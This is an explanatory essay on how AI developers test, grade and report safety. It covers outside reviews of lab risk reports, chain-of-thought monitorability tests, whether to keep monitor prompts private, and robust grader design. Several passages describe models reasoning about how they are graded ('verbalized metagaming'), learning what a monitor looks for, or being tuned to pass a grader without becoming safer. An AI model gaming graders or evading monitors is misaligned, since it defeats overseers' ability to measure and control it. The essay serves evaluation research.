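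METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, had different terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but disputed part of the underlying assessment, and these disagreements are more useful to readers than the agreement.

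### Publishing monitorability tests

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommended that developers create and publish tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) says once standard tests exist, developers should run them and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". It also recommends using the scores to choose between algorithms, training data and model designs. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

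The Forum describes tests that give a model's reasoning a "concrete score for its transparency", but doesn't ask developers to report which monitor produced the score or the prompt it was given. Because the score also depends on the monitor, a developer that upgraded its monitor while testing a new model design could wrongly attribute a higher score to the design.

OpenAI published most of its own test data in April, along with code for calculating its monitorability metric, g-mean². It left out some tests that rely on private or restricted data, and its published results for some others cover only part of the original material. For instance, the impossible coding tasks include only those built from LiveBench, a public benchmark. Guan and colleagues hope other developers will begin reporting the monitorability of their models too.

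OpenAI's code shows how to run the tests, but it isn't a complete evaluation program. It demonstrates the calculation with made-up model and monitor outputs, and OpenAI doesn't plan to maintain that demonstration. Another developer has to connect the model it wants to test and choose a monitor, so two companies could use the same data and formula and still get scores that aren't comparable.

OpenAI also commits to reporting monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It withholds a result if there are too few cases. For example, tests without an intervention need at least three positive cases. With two, the measured sensitivity could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

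### Official rules

Regulation now also affects how developers document their risk assessments. Anthropic's compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI documents how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. Anthropic has outside evaluators test different versions of a model under this framework, including versions without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in its risk assessments and release decisions.

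### The case for keeping prompts private

A published prompt can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic trains its models partly on public information from the internet, which it collects with a web crawler. If a system card includes a monitor's prompt, a future model could therefore learn what the monitor looks for. The crawler follows website owners' instructions about what it may collect, so a lab could exclude its own page, but excluding every copy would be hard.

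Models already reason about how they will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming" when it appears in the chain of thought. A model that knew the exact rubric might tailor its answers to it without behaving any more safely. People trying to misuse a model could also use a monitor's prompt to disguise what they are doing.

These concerns are stronger for monitoring prompts than for benchmark grading prompts. A monitor that watches agents in daily use is a safeguard, and revealing its prompt could make it less effective. Leaking the prompt of a grader that only scores a finished benchmark would mainly make future test results less trustworthy. Evaluators already use many public grading prompts, including the defaults in Inspect.

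Keeping a grader's prompt secret also can't stop a model from learning what the grader rewards if the lab uses the same grader in training, because the model can learn this from its scores. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it's hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

Cotra's larger objection is that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that others could clearly verify or refute. An auditor can check whether a lab followed an agreed method, but researchers still have to work out what that method should be. They can't improve a grader's prompt, or test how much its wording matters, if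 only the lab has seen it.

### Disclosure to outside evaluators

A lab can show its prompts to outside evaluators without publishing them. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it gave two outside researchers access to its internal monitor's prompts and configuration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). Evaluators with this access could reword a prompt, run both versions on the same transcripts and publish the difference in results without revealing either version.

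Outsiders would also need the transcripts to check a monitor's verdicts, and labs have a separate reason not to publish those. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public release of models' internal reasoning because developers might then train models to produce reasoning that looks good to the public, which could make it less useful for monitoring. Giving outsiders private access to the transcripts lets them check the verdicts without creating that incentive.

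According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of this kind. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their work would include checking that Anthropic follows its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess its training processes as well as finished models.

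*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor with such close ties to a client would have to withdraw.

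The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can say when redactions matter, which helps readers judge a particular review, but that right doesn't oblige a company to allow the next one. The objection about independence is weaker where METR has published unwelcome findings, as it did about Anthropic's monitoring. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so readers can compare its judgements over time.

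Labs that give outside evaluators private access could still disclose more publicly. A lab could name its grader, report the grader's overall agreement with human labels and state how much rewording the prompt changed a score, without revealing the prompt itself. Error rates broken down by type of misconduct are more sensitive because they would show where a monitor is weakest, so a lab might reasonably share them only with outside evaluators.

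## How should a lab vary, test and report these choices?

A lab should write several defensible versions of its prompts before it sees any results, run them all on every tested model, and publish every score. If all the versions lead to the same decision, the lab doesn't have to settle which wording is best. If they don't, people need to read the responses on which the versions disagree. In order, the steps are:

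1. Write down the claim and the decision it supports, such as "release the model if fewer than 10% of its responses are harmful".
2. List every text and setting that could change the score, from the task prompt to the rule for unreadable grades.
3. Fix the analysis, including the decision rule and the size of difference that is too small to matter.
4. Write several defensible wordings of the texts on the list.
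5. Run every wording on every tested model.
6. Repeat each wording unchanged, and add placebo edits such as an extra space.
7. Have people label a random sample of each tested model's responses, and a sample of those on which the wordings disagree.
8. Check the grader on unfamiliar outputs, such as responses to a new kind of attack.
9. Publish every result with the exact prompts, thresholds, model versions and dates.

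A lab has to finish the first four steps before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can keep writing new wordings until one gives the result it wants. The claim also determines what belongs in the test. A lab worried about weapons should set a limit for weapons requests alone, because copyright requests could otherwise decide whether the model passes.

### Choosing what to vary

Testing every combination of choices quickly becomes impractical. Five versions each of the task prompt, scaffold, monitor prompt, feedback wrapper, grader template and scoring rule make 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Changing one at a time and leaving the rest at their usual settings takes 25 runs. Changing them singly misses effects that appear only in combination, so the lab should then test all combinations of the two or three choices that mattered most.

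A safety lab should vary both the grader model and the wording of its prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the grader model accounted for more of the variation between grader designs than anything else they changed, while reducing a grader's reasoning effort affected neither its accuracy nor its leniency. In Zhang's HarmBench experiment, wording mattered about as much as the grader model. The largest gap was 24.2 percentage points from wording alone and 25.0 when Zhang spread the templates over three grader models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's graders were marking exams and were given the correct answer, which leaves less room for interpretation than a judgement about harm.

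It is easy to overlook the number of criteria in a rubric. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, present software from Microsoft that runs an audit from a written list of choices, so that each reported rate comes with the choices behind it. Their rubric for deception has ten criteria, and a conversation fails if it breaks any one of them. Suppose the grader wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, and these errors are independent. With k criteria, the chance that it fails an honest conversation is:

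false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If each criterion has a 2% false-positive rate, the overall rate with ten criteria is 18%. A lab that splits a broad criterion into several narrow ones could therefore make an unchanged model look worse.

A wording is a fair alternative only if it keeps the same definition of harm. If the definition changes, the lab should report that wording's result separately. There is no tested rule for how many wordings a grader needs. Noël's estimate of nine or ten is for framings used to measure evaluation awareness, and a grader could need a quite different number.

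### Preregistration and specification curves

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measurements and analysis in a dated document before collecting the data. Psychologists turned to it after many published findings failed to replicate, partly because a researcher with many possible analyses can usually find one that gives a striking result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* borrows preregistration from psychology, and equivalence tests and blinding from clinical trials. Blinding here meant removing signs of the model and scaffold from responses before grading them.

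The plan for that experiment was to have a language model grade refusals, but an early version of the paper used a keyword rule instead. Having the plan didn't prevent this, but it made the departure visible, and Gringras later graded the responses as planned. The plan was also flawed, because its sycophancy questions turned out to be factual questions about AI. Gringras registered new ones in an addendum and kept the originals as a control. The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which have since been corrected.

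A preregistered test can also prevent unsupported recommendations. Noël's early results seemed to favour leaving out a model's first and last layers when searching for the best layer. A preregistered test on new framings found no clear benefit, and Noël withdrew the recommendation. A lab that wants to keep its prompts private could preregister by depositing its plan with an outside evaluator instead of publishing it.

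Specification-curve analysis shows how results vary across the choices that remain open. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, reruns the analysis with every combination, and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid under the curve shows which options produced each result. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson described the method in 2020, four years after Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the closely related multiverse analysis. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) links both methods to studies in which many teams analysed the same data, including one where seventy teams reached diverging findings from a single set of brain scans. Social scientists now use specification curves on a large scale. For example, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran one earlier study with 960 combinations of choices.

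Gringras's main curve combined three selections of tests, three selections of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, which makes 18 versions of the analysis. In all 18, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the odds of a safe answer to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds with direct calls, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on any of the three choices. The direction did change for the multi-agent scaffold. The main analysis found a loss of 0.8 points, but in a broader set of versions that varied nine choices, 74.2% showed a significant improvement.

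A curve covers only the choices its author thought of. Gringras listed 29 choices but varied at most nine. The versions also share the same data, so 18 results that agree are much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments that agree.

### Repeat runs and human labels

Each wording needs its own repeat run, because some wordings give less consistent results than others. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran each set at least twice. Repeating the default instructions moved the overall score by about 1 point but changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. When the instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning, a repeat changed the outcome on only 5.6%. When comparing these two sets of instructions, Yorke therefore subtracts the average of their repeat rates from the percentage of prompts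 on which their outcomes differ.

Switching from the default to verdicts without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes, which is 28.2 points more than the average for repeats of the two versions, (21.2 + 5.6)/2 or 13.4%. Criteria that put accuracy first changed 6.7 points more outcomes than repeats did, but moved the overall score by only half a point. A lab that needs only the overall score could ignore that difference, but not one that uses individual verdicts to decide which transcripts its staff read. Yorke chose two models of similar quality, so borderline cases were common, and the changes would probably be rarer in a test with clearer cases.

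Small changes in the total score can also change a model's rank when models' scores are close. In three identical runs with Yorke's default instructions, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

Repeating only the grading can understate the noise in a result. Fogliato and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 conversations with a simulated user. When they graded the same conversations five times, 81% to 83% complied with the rubric. When they also reran the conversations, the rate ranged from 82% to 87%. A lab that compares two versions of a model needs the wider range, because both versions will produce new conversations.

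Human labels are most informative where wordings or graders disagree. GPT-5.5 graded 82% of the conversations as compliant and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 80% as compliant, but they disagreed on 26 of the 120 conversations. Opus more often flagged mild concessions to a user who kept pushing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. Staff could read those 26 conversations, decide whether a mild concession counts as deception, and then rewrite the rubric.

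The lab also needs the random sample, since every wording could miss the same harmful response. To estimate error rates from both samples together, it has to weight each response based on its chance of being chosen. To test the grader on unfamiliar outputs, the lab could set aside one tested model and one kind of attack while it develops the template, then have people check the grader's verdicts on both. If accuracy drops sharply, the lab shouldn't rely on the grader for the next new attack.

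### Applying a 10% cutoff

Suppose a lab releases a model only if its harmful-response rate is below 10%. The cutoff is invented, but the rates in the table come from Zhang's 12 grader templates.

| Tested model | Lowest rate | Average rate | Highest rate | Templates under which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 10.5% | 17.7% | 6 |
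| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 0 |

(GLM-5's row is less certain than the others. Its rates here span almost 19 points, but Zhang's separate check on unreadable replies gives a gap of 6.4.)

Three models get the same result whichever template the lab uses. For the other three, the outcome depends on the decision rule.

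**One fixed wording** requires the fewest verdicts, 400 per model, but the choice of template can decide the result. Five of the six models would pass under two of the 12 templates, while only two models would pass under six other templates. The cutoff means very little if the lab picks its template after seeing these figures.

**The average** requires 4,800 verdicts per model. MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 pass on this measure, and Kimi K2.5 fails by half a point. But the average depends on which templates the lab includes. The third version in each of Zhang's four groups tended to be strict, and without those four templates, Kimi would pass with an average of 8.0%.

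Averaging can also mix a good template with a bad one. In the earlier hypothetical example, the model's true rate was 10%, but the measured rate was 13.5% with the original wording and 27.5% with the stricter one. The average, 20.5%, is much further from the true rate than the original wording's result. The lab needs human labels to tell which template is better.

**The worst-case rule** passes a model only if its highest rate across templates is below 10%. It needs the same number of verdicts as the average and passes the same two models here, but it would fail a model with an average of 6% and a single result of 11%. This rule protects best against missed harm, but one badly written template can make a safe model fail. Extra templates can raise the highest rate but never lower it, so the rule penalises a lab for testing more thoroughly. The lab or an outside evaluator should fix the set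 of templates in advance so that the lab isn't tempted to test fewer.

All three rules need to allow for chance. With 400 requests, a measured rate must be about 7.4% or lower for the whole 95% interval to fall below 10%. By that standard, Kimi would pass under four templates instead of six, Sonnet under two instead of three, and GLM-5 under none.

The best rule depends on which error is worse. If a missed harm could be catastrophic, a lab could reasonably use the worst-case result and accept that it will sometimes hold back a safe model. For less serious harms, it could accept unanimous results and have people review split ones. Here, people would label responses from Kimi, Sonnet and GLM-5, starting with those on which the templates disagree. The lab would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous results, because all 12 templates ran on the same grader model and could lead it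 to make the same mistakes.

Testing many wordings costs money, and the amount varies a lot between stages. Zhang's main analysis took 28,812 verdicts, and Yorke made 17,000 grader calls in one day. Both regraded saved responses, which is usually cheap. Testing a new wording of a task prompt, scaffold or feedback wrapper requires running the agent again, and human labels are often the most expensive part. A lab can save money by trying all the wordings on a small random subset and running the full set only for models near the cutoff, provided it writes that rule into its plan.

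### Publishing the results

A lab should publish the score from every wording, since an average hides how much the scores vary. It should include the exact prompts and thresholds with the scores, or give them to an outside evaluator if publishing them would weaken a safeguard. It should also report the date of each evaluation, because companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 papers in which only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place.

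Fiedler's checklist for graders adds the grader's error rates on each tested model, the number of human labels, whether the models in a comparison shared those labels, and what the confidence interval covers. An interval that accounts only for the choice of requests will be too narrow if the grader's error rates are uncertain. If the grader is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the statistical method that gives the most favourable result. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a checklist that starts with a more basic item, whether the model graded other models' outputs or labelled text from elsewhere.

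Fogliato and colleagues propose that a difference between two models' results shouldn't decide a release if reasonable alternative choices would shift the results by more than that difference. The rule is sensible but untested, like much of the advice in this area.

| Practice | What researchers have tested | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings | Rewording can move a harm rate by more than 20 points (Zhang) | That publishing the range makes a benchmark more useful |
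| Repeat runs | Repeats alone change many verdicts, at a rate that depends on the wording (Yorke) | How many repeats a safety test needs |
| Separate labels for each model | Shared labels made a wrong comparison worse on exam questions (Fiedler) | Which grader error rates are good enough for a release decision |
| Preregistration | It exposed a change of scoring method (Gringras) and led to the withdrawal of a recommendation (Noël) | That it would make labs' own evaluations more reliable |
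| Tests in several formats and scaffolds | Both can change a safety score (Gringras) | Making such tests compulsory before release |

Gringras would require every safety benchmark to be run in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, which the paper rates as low cost. Models meant for use as agents would also need a test with a scaffold that splits up the task, which it rates as medium cost. According to Gringras, neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST AI 800-2, a US government document on automated benchmark tests, requires both formats. The measured effects are a good reason to run these tests, but a legal requirement needs more support because the experiment covered four benchmarks and didn't examine whether the extra scores would improve decisions.

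### The case for and against a standard template

If every lab used the same grader, prompt and scoring rule, scores would be easier to compare and no lab could gain an advantage by picking a lenient wording. OLMES, a proposed standard for capability benchmarks, covers choices such as prompt formatting and task definition. Safety graders have no equivalent standard, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff note that researchers typically choose the prompt, scale and model by intuition.

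The main objection is that identical grading isn't necessarily fair. Fogliato and colleagues had three models grade the same deception conversations. The table shows the share of conversations that complied with the rubric.

| Grader | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

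GPT-5.5 would lead Opus by 18 points if GPT-5.5 were the standard grader, but trail by 17 if Opus were. Either result would be reproducible in the sense that every lab followed the same rules, but at least one would rank the models in the wrong order. A standard can therefore give every lab the same wrong answer, and its official status could make people less likely to question that answer.

Developers could also tune their models to a standard grading template. Graders' scores depend on style as well as content, so a developer might learn which phrasing the grader accepts and train a model to use it, without making the responses any less harmful. Keeping the template secret would slow this down, but it would also prevent outside researchers from looking for its flaws.

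A lab could always report the result from a standard template, for comparison with other labs, along with results from several other templates. People outside the development team could write some of these new for each release and keep them private until testing ends. If a model does much better on the standard template than on the new ones, it may have been tuned to the standard template, or the new templates may be stricter. Grading an older model's saved responses with the new templates would help distinguish these explanations, because stricter templates should worsen the older model's results too.
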